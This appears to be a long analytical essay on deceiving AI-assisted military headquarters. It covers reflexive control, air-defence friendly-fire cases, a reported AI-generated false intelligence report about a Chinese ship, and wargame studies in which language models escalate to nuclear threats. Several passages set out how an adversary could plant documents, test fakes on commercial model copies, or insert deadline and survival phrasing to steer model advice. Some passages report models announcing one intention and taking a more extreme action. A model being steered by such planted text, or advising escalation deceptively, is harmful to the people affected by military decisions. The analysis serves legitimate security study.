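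An attacker can also create distrust on purpose. In *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics*, a master's thesis, US Marine Corps captain Thompson (2021) argues that a user who distrusts an AI system will either check it so closely that it no longer saves time or stop using it. Thompson also argues that feelings and social norms influence trust independently of how well the system works. If so, an attacker without access to the software could damage trust in it by spreading a rumour that it had caused a friendly-fire incident. The thesis analyses possible methods but doesn't test them on a working headquarters.

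The flood of alerts could have the same effect. If half of the original 120 alerts pointed to something real, officers who examined 30 would find about 15 real ones. After the attacker adds 240 false alerts, they would find about five in the 30 they examine. An officer who sees five out of six alerts turn out to be false has good reason to take the next one less seriously, even if it concerns the real launcher. Telling the staff to trust the machine less would protect them from a decoy but make this problem worse.

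### Three air defence shootdowns

Three accidents show different ways the relationship between a crew and its machines can fail. Nobody has publicly linked any of them to enemy deception of an AI system.

In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The crew may have misread the information rather than rejected it, since the ship's data correctly showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

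During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had wrongly classified the friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and the operators trusted the classification. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses army and navy air defence incidents as one of its three case studies of automation bias.

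The crew of the USS Gettysburg was overloaded and mistakenly believed that the ship's faulty equipment worked. On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser fired two missiles at American F/A-18s near the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the other passed a plane-length or two behind a second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. The data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours, and the system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks. People on the Gettysburg thought that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown". Investigators blamed, among other things, "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

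A missing friendly signal is strong evidence of an enemy only if the equipment works. Suppose the initial odds that an object is an enemy missile are 1 to 10, and enemy missiles never send the signal. If friendly jets fail to send it 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 100, and a missing signal raises the odds to 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. If the equipment misses half of all friendly jets, the ratio is only 2, and the probability is about 17%. According to The Washington Times (2025), the operators had come on duty at a shift change and did not know about the malfunction, so they had no reason to discount the missing signal.

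The crew had also been under heavy pressure. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Houthi forces in Yemen had launched drones and missiles earlier than the crew expected. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes how the air picture quickly filled with returning aircraft while other tracks also needed attention.

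Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology and called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when they see a mistake.

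Even direct contrary evidence did not lead to a quick correction. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and word of possible friendly fire spread through the group. According to the investigation, the battle watch captain still gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

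## How a false report becomes a military order

The Gettysburg's crew fired on friendly jets because of faulty equipment and a false belief about it. No enemy had caused either problem. An enemy who wanted to cause such an order would have to get false information past the sensors, the software and the staff, and then predict how the commander would act on it. Soviet researchers were studying how to predict commanders' decisions decades before any headquarters had a language model.

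### Reflexive control

Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet mathematician and psychologist, developed the theory of reflexive control in the 1960s. He described it as giving an opponent the grounds from which they will derive a decision. The attacker models how the opponent decides, picks the most useful conclusion, and supplies premises that lead to it. Because the opponent does the reasoning, the decision seems to be their own.

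In Lefebvre's scheme, a conflict includes the actual ground, each side's picture of the ground, and each side's picture of what the other believes. Each side's decision depends on its picture of the conflict, its goal and its method of choosing, and an attacker can try to change any of them. Suppose a headquarters wants to destroy launchers before they fire, and strikes any location where it puts the chance of a launcher above 80%. An attacker can make it waste missiles on an empty wood without changing its goal or rule, for example by placing a decoy there that raises the estimate above that threshold.

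A headquarters that realises the attacker knows its rule can pretend to be fooled and watch what the attacker does next. In *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (2004), a widely cited account of the theory, US analyst Timothy Thomas writes that Russian theorists expect the side that can better imitate the other's thinking to have the advantage, so they want to know as much as possible about enemy commanders, including their personal characteristics. In one of his examples, the Soviets paraded dummy missiles to make the West overrate Soviet forces and to send Western scientists after useless designs. The example is good evidence of what Soviet planners intended, but it would be much harder to trace a particular Western decision to those missiles.

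Thomas also describes how a Russian officer, S. Leonenko, thought about computers in the 1990s. Leonenko expected that a computer could compare data fast enough to expose a false picture, but that it might be easier to deceive because it lacks human intuition.

### When part of the opponent's reasoning is software

An attacker with a copy of one of today's commercial language models, which Leonenko did not have in mind, can test false documents on it thousands of times. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal AI tools are mostly copies of commercial ones with superficial changes, according to *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV. If that is right, an adversary can buy access to something close to what an American analyst uses, write 200 versions of a false document, and keep the one that most often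 produces the desired answer. Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon aims to give such models to about three million staff, so a false document that works in one office may work in many.

Public documents also reveal something about the other side's software. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that China's armed forces published in 2023 and 2024, in fields including command, intelligence and targeting. Such requests help show what a military wants to buy, but they are less useful for learning how the finished system weighs one report against another.

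A copy also has limits. Suppose a false document produces the wanted answer 90% of the time on a commercial model. The headquarters version has other instructions and can search secret records, so the attacker puts the chance that it behaves like the copy at 60%, and expects the document to work only 10% of the time if it does not:

chance of the wanted answer = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The decision rule may be secret even when the model is not. In the earlier example of a false photograph, the chance of a launcher was 30% based on the secret evidence, and the headquarters would act above 80%. An attacker who knows both figures needs a false item with a likelihood ratio of just over 9.3. An attacker who knows the first figure, but knows only that the threshold is between 80% and 95%, needs a ratio of more than 44 to be sure of crossing it. A fake that persuasive has to copy more features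 of the real thing, and each feature is another chance for someone to notice a mistake.

There may also be no numerical threshold to discover, because a commander can accept the software's assessment and still wait, ask for another drone flight, or refuse because of a political instruction that isn't in any database.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relies on four anonymous sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The story concerns a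 chatbot's mistake, and no outlet reports that an adversary caused it.

The chain began with information from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about that information. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it isn't clear whether the analyst used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform.

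The chatbot's answer drew on both open sources and signals intelligence (intercepted communications). Accounts differ on whether the system or the analyst brought them together. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the system combined public information with classified intercepts from government databases. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed it both kinds of material. If the system did its own searching, as most of the longer retellings suggest, a deceiver's planted web page could have entered the analysis without any person choosing it.

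The chatbot then wrongly identified the ship as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN could not find out what the cargo was, so outsiders can't judge whether the system mistook one industrial part for a similar one, as a tired analyst might have, or produced the finding from almost no evidence.

The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it. The formatting added no evidence, but officers are used to trusting documents in that format, and little in this one suggested that its central claim was a chatbot's answer.

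The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of the four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* adds that they went back to the original data and found inconsistencies in how the cargo had been identified. The Jerusalem Post credits a special operations analyst with the discovery, but this is probably a misreading, since in the other accounts such an analyst wrote the report. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

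The reason for the closer look isn't public. If every boarding operation requires officials to go back to the raw intelligence, the safeguard worked, though very late, but if one officer happened to find the report odd, it might have got through on another day. One source said it "almost started a war". Perfil notes more cautiously that there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether a boarding would have led to a clash.

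CNN's sources also said such errors were not isolated. Some experienced intelligence officials thought AI had put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and several sources worried that younger analysts trusted the tools too readily. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials said there is no single standard for checking AI-generated information.

### Where an adversary could have intervened

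An adversary might want such a boarding, for instance a third state that hoped to set Washington and Beijing against each other. The same steps look like this from that adversary's side:

| Step | What an adversary could have tried | What could have stopped the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo data reach the analyst | Falsify the ship's papers | Port or sales records that contradict them |
| The analyst asks a chatbot | Almost nothing | An analyst who studies another ship or reads the manifest unaided |
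| The system merges its sources | Plant public pages about the cargo, or send messages meant for interception | Genuine intercepts that contradict the false story |
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | Test wordings on commercial chatbots | A different model, or a different answer to the same question |
| AI formats the report | Nothing needed | A label stating that the finding came from a chatbot |
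| Forces prepare to board | Choose a subject that commanders can't ignore | A commander who prefers to follow the ship and wait |
| Officials check the report | Create time pressure, for example with a ship about to reach port | A return to the original cargo data |

The adversary's best opportunities to interfere come early, in the ship's papers and the public sources. After the false finding appeared, the analyst formatted it, the distribution system carried it to commanders, and its subject made it urgent. An adversary who could reliably produce such a finding would therefore need to do almost nothing to bring about several of the later steps.

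But the incident is weak evidence that anyone could reliably cause such a false finding. A chatbot that makes occasional mistakes will eventually make a dangerous one about some ship, whereas a deceiver needs a particular mistake about a particular ship at a time when an analyst happens to ask about it. The incident also doesn't show how often false findings occur. CNN heard about a report that nearly led to an operation, but journalists would rarely hear about false findings that analysts quickly discarded.

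Two of the obstacles would have taken little effort to put in place. With a label on the finding, every reader would have known to look for the evidence behind it, and the error came to light once somebody compared the finding with the manifest. Neither would be as effective against a deliberate deception. If the adversary had falsified the manifest, the officials who checked the original data would have found that it supported the report.

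### The school in Minab

A premise can also become false when circumstances change and nobody updates it. In February 2026, a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, puts the number of dead at almost 200 children and adults. OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives a figure of over 160 civilians.

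The accounts disagree about what part AI played. The OECD entry attributes the deaths to a reported error in AI-enabled target recognition, which suggests that software misidentified the building. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and the OECD states that it does not represent the organisation's official views. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command created the targeting coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. In that version, an old record was enough to cause the strike, whether or not any AI system processed it afterwards.

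In a third version, which combines the two, an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, cited public reports of this and wrote to the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence in September 2026, asking for inspectors general to investigate both Minab and the Chinese ship. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

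The outdated record is the best-supported explanation, since it appears in both the preliminary findings and the senators' letter. There is much less evidence for a recognition error. It is still unclear whether software selected the building, ranked it, or only passed on coordinates that people had already approved. Air Force Times cites a Washington Post report that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the campaign, but that total doesn't show how the school got on the list.

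Correct information may have been available. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. CNN also reported, according to Report, that commanders had ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. US forces can check the intelligence behind a target through an optional procedure called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a new campaign, but according to The Decoder, it is unclear whether anyone started it. If the note and the warning both existed, more data would not have prevented the strike, because someone still had to connect what was already known to the entry on the target list.

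A deceiver could use the same weakness without forging anything, though none of these accounts describes a deception. An army could move its command post out of a building already in the enemy's database and let the outdated entry draw missiles to the old site. This takes little effort and is hard to detect, because the record was true when an analyst wrote it. But the army can't control when the enemy will act on the entry, or whether someone will check it first.

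### How often would a planned reaction succeed?

An invented example shows how quickly the uncertainty adds up. Suppose a deception has to pass four steps. The false item reaches the system with a chance of 0.5, the software draws the wanted conclusion with a chance of 0.5, the staff pass it on with a chance of 0.4, and the commander gives the order the attacker wants with a chance of 0.3:

chance of success = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%

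Each figure has to be the chance that an item passes that step, given that it has passed the earlier ones. The 0.4, for example, should be how often staff pass on a false finding that already looks like an official report. The rate for raw reports could be quite different.

An attacker with a 3% chance of success on each attempt has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, because the chance that all 20 fail is 0.97^20, or about 54%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that failures raise no alarm, and both assumptions are doubtful.

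Repeated attempts may not be independent. A 0.3 chance at the last step could mean that any commander gives the order the attacker wants three times in ten, or that three commanders in ten always give it and the other seven never do. In the second case, an attacker who faces the same commander every time has a 70% chance of facing one who will never give the order, however many false items get through. Attempts against the software may also be linked, because a program that rejects one false manifest will probably reject the next one like it.

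Failed attempts can also alert the headquarters. Suppose each failure has a 10% chance of exposing the campaign, after which the staff reject anything similar. Each attempt then has a 3% chance of succeeding, a 9.7% chance of ending the campaign, and an 87.3% chance of failing without being exposed, which lets the attacker try again.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts |
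|---|---|
| Independent attempts, no alarm | 46% |
| The same commander, who always or never reacts as wanted | 26% |
| The same, with software that always or never draws the wanted conclusion | 15% |
| Independent attempts, 10% risk of exposure after each failure | 22% |
| Independent attempts, no alarm, false item perfected on an exact copy of the software | 71% |

Even unlimited attempts would raise the chance of success only to about 24%, because the staff would discover the campaign first in the other 76% of cases.

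An exact copy of the software raises the chance at the second step from 0.5 to 1, which doubles the chance per attempt to 6% (last row). It can't do more than that, because the item still has to get in and people still have to act on it. Automation bias would raise the chance at the third step, and if nearly every false finding got past the staff, controlling the software would be much more useful.

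Attacks on 20 different headquarters would be closer to independent than 20 attacks on one, unless the first headquarters to discover the deception warned the others. An attacker who would welcome a clash in any month of the year has time for 20 attempts, but one who needs a brigade to stay where it is on a particular night may have time for only three. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is about 9%.

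### Predicting what the opponent will do

The figure of 0.3 for the commander's reaction is the hardest of the four to estimate. The attacker can improve the other three with better fakes and more tests, but usually cannot test how the commander will react. A headquarters that believes there is a launcher in the wood might strike it, move its own troops out of range, send a drone, or do nothing because it has better targets.

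The attacker also learns very little from a failure. In the example, 97 attempts in 100 fail. In about 50 of them the false item never reached the system, in 25 the software didn't produce the conclusion the attacker wanted, in 15 the staff stopped it, and in 7 the commander chose a different action. All 97 can look the same from outside. An attacker who sees no effect and makes the fake more convincing will often be fixing a step that was not the problem.

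Open data may provide some feedback on the last step. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Chinese firm, Jing'an, that claims to have tracked more than 100 US warships and dozens of military aircraft within days by comparing ship and flight data. US officials and former analysts doubt that such firms can penetrate stealth communications, but they find the trend worrying. An observer with good tracking data might see aircraft take off after a false report, but could not tell which document had led to the flights or what the officers on the ground were discussing.

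Politics inside the opponent's headquarters adds another difficulty. In China, subordinates filter intelligence to match what their leaders expect, according to *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) from FPRI, a US foreign policy think tank. A false report that matches those expectations could easily reach the leader. One that contradicts them might be softened or withheld, and the leader would then act on something other than what the attacker wrote.

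Reactions are easier to predict when the opponent has few options and a settled routine. Maurin's false radio call from the trench at Kotlyne worked within minutes because soldiers who overhear an enemy in a nearby trench will very probably go and look. A decision to board a Chinese ship involves more people, more alternatives and much higher stakes.

An attacker is also more likely to succeed with a less ambitious goal. Suppose any reaction that takes up the headquarters' time or attention is enough, not only a strike on the wood. If the chance at the last step rises from 0.3 to 0.8, each attempt has an 8% chance of success, and 20 attempts have an 81% chance of at least one success under the same generous assumptions. Confusing or delaying a headquarters is therefore a more realistic aim than steering it to one chosen order. The Chinese ship would likewise have been a partial success for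 an adversary even though nobody boarded it, because aircraft and boarding teams spent part of a war preparing for a target that did not exist.

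## How language models advise in simulated crises

An attacker who tests false documents on a copy of a headquarters' language model can also learn how the model tends to advise. The attacker could exploit those tendencies even without false information, because two accurate descriptions of the same facts may lead the model to recommend different actions. If a model reliably recommends escalation when a text mentions a deadline or a threat to national survival, an attacker who wants escalation only has to get such a mention into the text the model reads.

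An attacker can also exploit a model that reliably advises restraint, for example by moving launchers forward with less fear of a response.

### Early experiments

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a Taiwan Strait wargame that George Mason University held in December 2023. A team of people and OpenAI's GPT-4 separately played the same American officials against a China team, also made up of people. The human team threatened force and launched cyber attacks, while GPT-4 sought talks and tried to limit the confrontation. The China team backed down against the human team, but against GPT-4 it attacked two outlying islands to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. This fits the idea that a cautious adviser invites pressure, but it was a single game, and the Americans who played China were not fully separated from the human team.

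*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that three studies from 2024 found models less cautious or less predictable. Rivera and colleagues compared several models in wargames among invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In a US–China wargame, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts and that the models' answers changed with details of the scenario. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt or simply running it again was enough to change a model's decisions.

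### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

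The models chose from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw a written description of each action but not its value, which was between −95 and 1,000. The side whose action had the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ended the game. Actions at nuclear levels also had a 5–15% chance of causing an accident, in which the program replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one and notified only the side that had made the choice.

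In 95% of the games, at least one side reached 450, the level of a limited nuclear strike. This figure may slightly overstate how often nuclear weapons were used, because two kinds of nuclear threat rank above 450 on the scale. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its slightly less extreme choices. No model picked any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

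Payne varied the opponent, the scenario and the time limit. Nine games had no deadline apart from the general 40-turn maximum, and 12 had an enforced deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

| Measure | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won by Claude | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Games won by Gemini | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| Games won by GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's highest action in a game (median) | 175 | 900 |
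| Games in which GPT-5.2 reached 450 | 17% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 changed most when given a deadline. Without one, it typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward (175), but with one it typically went as far as threatening to destroy cities. Testing it only in open-ended crises would have made it look like a cautious adviser.

The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because two of the four deadline scenarios were also about national survival, and in one of them the prompt stated that success required decisive nuclear action. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The best evidence that the deadline itself mattered comes from a scenario about mining rights, in which the side holding more territory after 15 turns would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn, wrote that "the alternative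 is certain strategic defeat", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

An attacker can easily fake a deadline with a false report that the launcher will leave the wood within the hour, and doesn't have to alter any other evidence about the launcher.

The models also misjudged opponents that behaved consistently and then changed. In one game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, often doing less than it had announced. Gemini noted the pattern and predicted an all-out conventional attack on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned this. An enemy could deliberately set up such a surprise, for example by displaying false habits during peacetime exercises.

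### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues collected far more data by testing models on separate prompts instead of a long game. The team comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, and Scale AI, which sells military planning software. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and 25 each about arms control, building nuclear weapons, and stopping other states from building them. The researchers varied which state the model advised and, in the escalation scenarios, added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

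In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The main measure is the nuclear-option rate, the share of answers that recommend a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The last column of the table shows how that rate changed when the researchers added two sentences, one about a threat to the nation's survival and one that mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response.

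| Model | Nuclear-option rate | All five answers identical | Change with added sentences (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8.3% | 49% | +1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.7% | 36% | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 47% | +1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2% | 72% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | 47% | +4.2 |
| Qwen3 | 15.5% | 37% | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 25% | +8.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 22.9% | 31% | +4.1 |

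Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

The added sentences made a statistically significant difference for DeepSeek, GPT-5.2 and GLM. An attacker could plant text like this. In one typical version, analysts consider the opponent's recent actions a critical threat to national survival, and a staff officer might find such a line in any assessment by worried analysts. The two sentences always appeared together, so the experiment cannot show which one had the effect, and mentioning a nuclear strike alone may have been enough.

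For a single question, the lever is weak. DeepSeek's rate rose from 15.8% to 24.0%, or about one extra nuclear recommendation for every 12 questions. An attacker who wanted to find such a framing would also have to see past the randomness in the answers. With n runs of each version, the typical random error in the measured difference is:

√(0.158 × 0.842 ÷ n + 0.240 × 0.760 ÷ n)

With 200 runs of each version, this comes to about 4 percentage points, or half the real difference. A few hundred runs on a commercial model cost little, so the attacker can find the framing that works best on average. But the headquarters may ask its question only once, and the attacker can't control which answer it gets.

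The model's consistency therefore matters to the attacker as much as its average recommendation. DeepSeek gave five identical answers to only a quarter of the escalation prompts. For 42% of the prompts, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model, so it would be the easiest to predict, but the added sentences had no effect on it. It also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers.

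The models' advice depended more on which state they were advising than on the added sentences. Across all models, the nuclear-option rate was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States; for GLM, it was 55% and 13%. The results suggest that the same false report from an attacker could produce very different advice for different states. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling these differences bias, since some may reflect real doctrine. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

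### The language of the prompt

In a smaller study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found the largest effect of wording. Touchent asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed nation on whether to strike a defenceless opponent. The prompts described the same strategic situation in each language and deliberately left out moral considerations.

In contested scenarios, Claude Sonnet recommended a launch 93% of the time in English and 17% of the time in Japanese. Where the strike was unnecessary, the rate was 40% in English and zero in Japanese. Where the strike made strategic sense, the rate barely differed between the two languages. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, the rate in contested scenarios fell from 93% to 37%, which means that much of the effect came from the language of the reasoning. The Japanese reasoning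 included phrases such as "moral cost" that had no counterpart in the prompt.

The reduction appeared in the Claude family, so it may not hold for other models. An attacker also rarely chooses the language in which a headquarters questions its software. An attacker would find it more useful to know whether a model's advice changes when only the retrieved documents are in another language. Jensen and colleagues used only English prompts, so their results could differ considerably for a headquarters that works in another language.

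### Where the intelligence was false or contradictory

The most direct test of deception would compare a model's advice on the same crisis with and without a false report. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues did this, and Touchent changed the language instead. The two teams' summaries of the 2024 studies don't mention such a test either.

One of Payne's scenarios comes close. Its prompt cites intelligence agencies that report "with high confidence" that the opponent is in the final stages of preparing a nuclear strike. Payne apparently gave both sides this warning before either had made a move, so it didn't describe anything the opposing model had done. One side's background briefing also contradicted the warning by rating confidence in intelligence about the opponent as "moderate with significant gaps".

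Claude identified the contradiction on the first turn against Gemini. It wrote that acting on flawed intelligence could cause the exchange it was trying to avoid, and it offered to return to the starting positions. Gemini backed off, and Claude later escalated gradually and won. In another game, Gemini seems to have had the same briefing but chose all-out nuclear war against GPT-5.2 on turn 4, on the grounds that the window for a pre-emptive strike was closing. By then GPT-5.2 had issued a final nuclear warning three turns in a row, so Gemini had evidence beyond the original report. These games show that one model can question a false warning and another can act on one, but two games are far too few to show how often either happens.

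The accidents misled the models in a different way, because the opponent saw a real escalation that nobody had ordered and could not tell it from a deliberate one. This happened in 86% of the games. Some models then tried to exploit the confusion. After one of its own accidents, for example, GPT-5.2 reasoned that the opponent might now think it unpredictable.

### Objections to the simulations

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two main studies. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than one answer in 10,000. In Payne's games, it reached the level of a nuclear strike every time it faced a deadline. Part of the gap arises because a game gives a model many chances to escalate. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two choices per turn. If each choice had an independent 5% chance of reaching that level, about 80% of the games would include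 at least one such choice. But GPT-5.2's rate on the benchmark was hundreds of times lower than 5%, so the design of the game must explain much of the rest.

Critics can say that Payne's prompts invite drama, since they describe humiliated hegemons, closing windows of opportunity and allies ready to defect. Payne replies that some historical background helps models draw on what they know, that each model played both sides, and that different models behaved very differently when given the same prompts. The last point shows that the prompts alone did not determine the outcome. But because every model received the dramatic prompts, this comparison doesn't show whether calmer ones would have led to as much nuclear use.

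The rules of the game also reward escalation. The side that escalates further gains territory, and a side can win by launching an all-out nuclear attack as long as the other doesn't launch in the same turn. A model may therefore never concede because it has learned that escalation wins the game. Payne considers other explanations, including the effects of training and a belief that any concession would ruin a state's reputation, but he did not run a version in which the rules rewarded concessions.

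Fixed answers have a similar problem. A real adviser could recommend talks, consulting allies or waiting for better intelligence, but the benchmark offers none of these as separate options. Jensen and colleagues respond that military planners also give commanders a short list of actions. They repeated a sample of the questions with "none of the above" added, and models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers. Across all subjects, in most cases where a model chose it, at least one of two expert reviewers judged the model's proposed alternative closest to the option it had usually picked before.

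Another criticism of simulated crises is that nobody dies in them. This is a serious problem for exercises with human players, who know that the stakes are not real. It may matter less for models, because a model in a real headquarters would also receive the crisis as text and would have no more to fear. Payne suggests that this lack of fear is one reason the models treated limited nuclear strikes as ordinary tools. A model might still respond differently to dry intelligence reports than to a prompt that reads like a game.

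Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. Payne expected this, and Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they tested. Payne sees parallels with his earlier experiments on older models, in which Gemini was also ruthless and OpenAI's models were also cooperative. But Claude Sonnet 4 made strategic nuclear threats in 64% of his games, while its successor was among the most restrained models in the benchmark. The two tests differ too much to show whether the successor is more restrained than Sonnet 4. An attacker who had studied one version would at least have to repeat the tests on the next.

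Finally, a person would still give the order. Both teams accept this. Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of those decisions. Both teams reply that a model can still influence the assessments and options that reach the decision-maker. The Taiwan wargame offers a little support for this. GPT-4 proposed evacuation plans and a public information campaign that the human team had not thought of, and Jaffer and Jones report that the players later said they would often have adopted such ideas. However, an evacuation plan is easier to accept than a nuclear threat, and neither of the 2026 teams measured how often a person would follow a model's advice to make a nuclear threat.

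## What deception does to crisis stability

Crisis stability is the degree to which each side in a crisis has no reason to strike first out of fear that the other will. Anyone deciding whether to strike first therefore has to judge whether the other side is about to strike. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both may want the burglar simply to leave, but either may still shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

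In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling examined how a modest initial fear can grow through what he called a "multiplier" effect, as each side worries about what the other fears. He asked whether this could happen even to two rational players who understood their predicament. The initial fear can be unfounded, so a deceiver can create it.

### The pre-emption threshold

Suppose that being struck first costs a side 100, striking first costs it 40, and peace costs nothing. Striking first is cheaper because it destroys some of the weapons the enemy would otherwise use, though the surviving ones still do damage. If the side thinks an attack will come with probability p, it compares two figures:

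expected cost of waiting = 100 × p

expected cost of striking first = 40

They are equal when p is 0.4. Above 40%, waiting costs more on average, and a side that follows these numbers strikes. The general rule for this pre-emption threshold is:

pre-emption threshold = cost of striking first ÷ cost of being struck first

At 45%, such a side would start a war even though it thought peace more likely than an attack.

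The threshold depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to hit back after absorbing an attack. If the enemy could retaliate almost in full, striking first might bring losses of 90 instead of 40, and the threshold would rise to 90%. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states which trust their ability to retaliate have less reason to take risks with automation in their nuclear forces.

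Leaders don't attach numbers to outcomes like this, and some would refuse to strike first at any probability. They also have more than two choices. A government can put its forces on alert or move launchers out of their garages without firing anything. Such steps make a surprise attack less damaging, but the other side may take them for preparations to attack.

### How one side's fear raises the other's

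Neither side knows the other's exact threshold, so each has to allow for the chance that a frightened opponent will strike. Suppose each side starts with a 10% estimate that the other will attack for its own reasons, then adds half a point for every point of fear it attributes to the other:

own estimate = 10 + 0.5 × the other side's estimate

Both estimates settle at 20%, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If each side instead adds 0.8 of a point, both settle at 50%, above the 40% threshold. The initial reasons for fear are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from how strongly the two sides react to each other.

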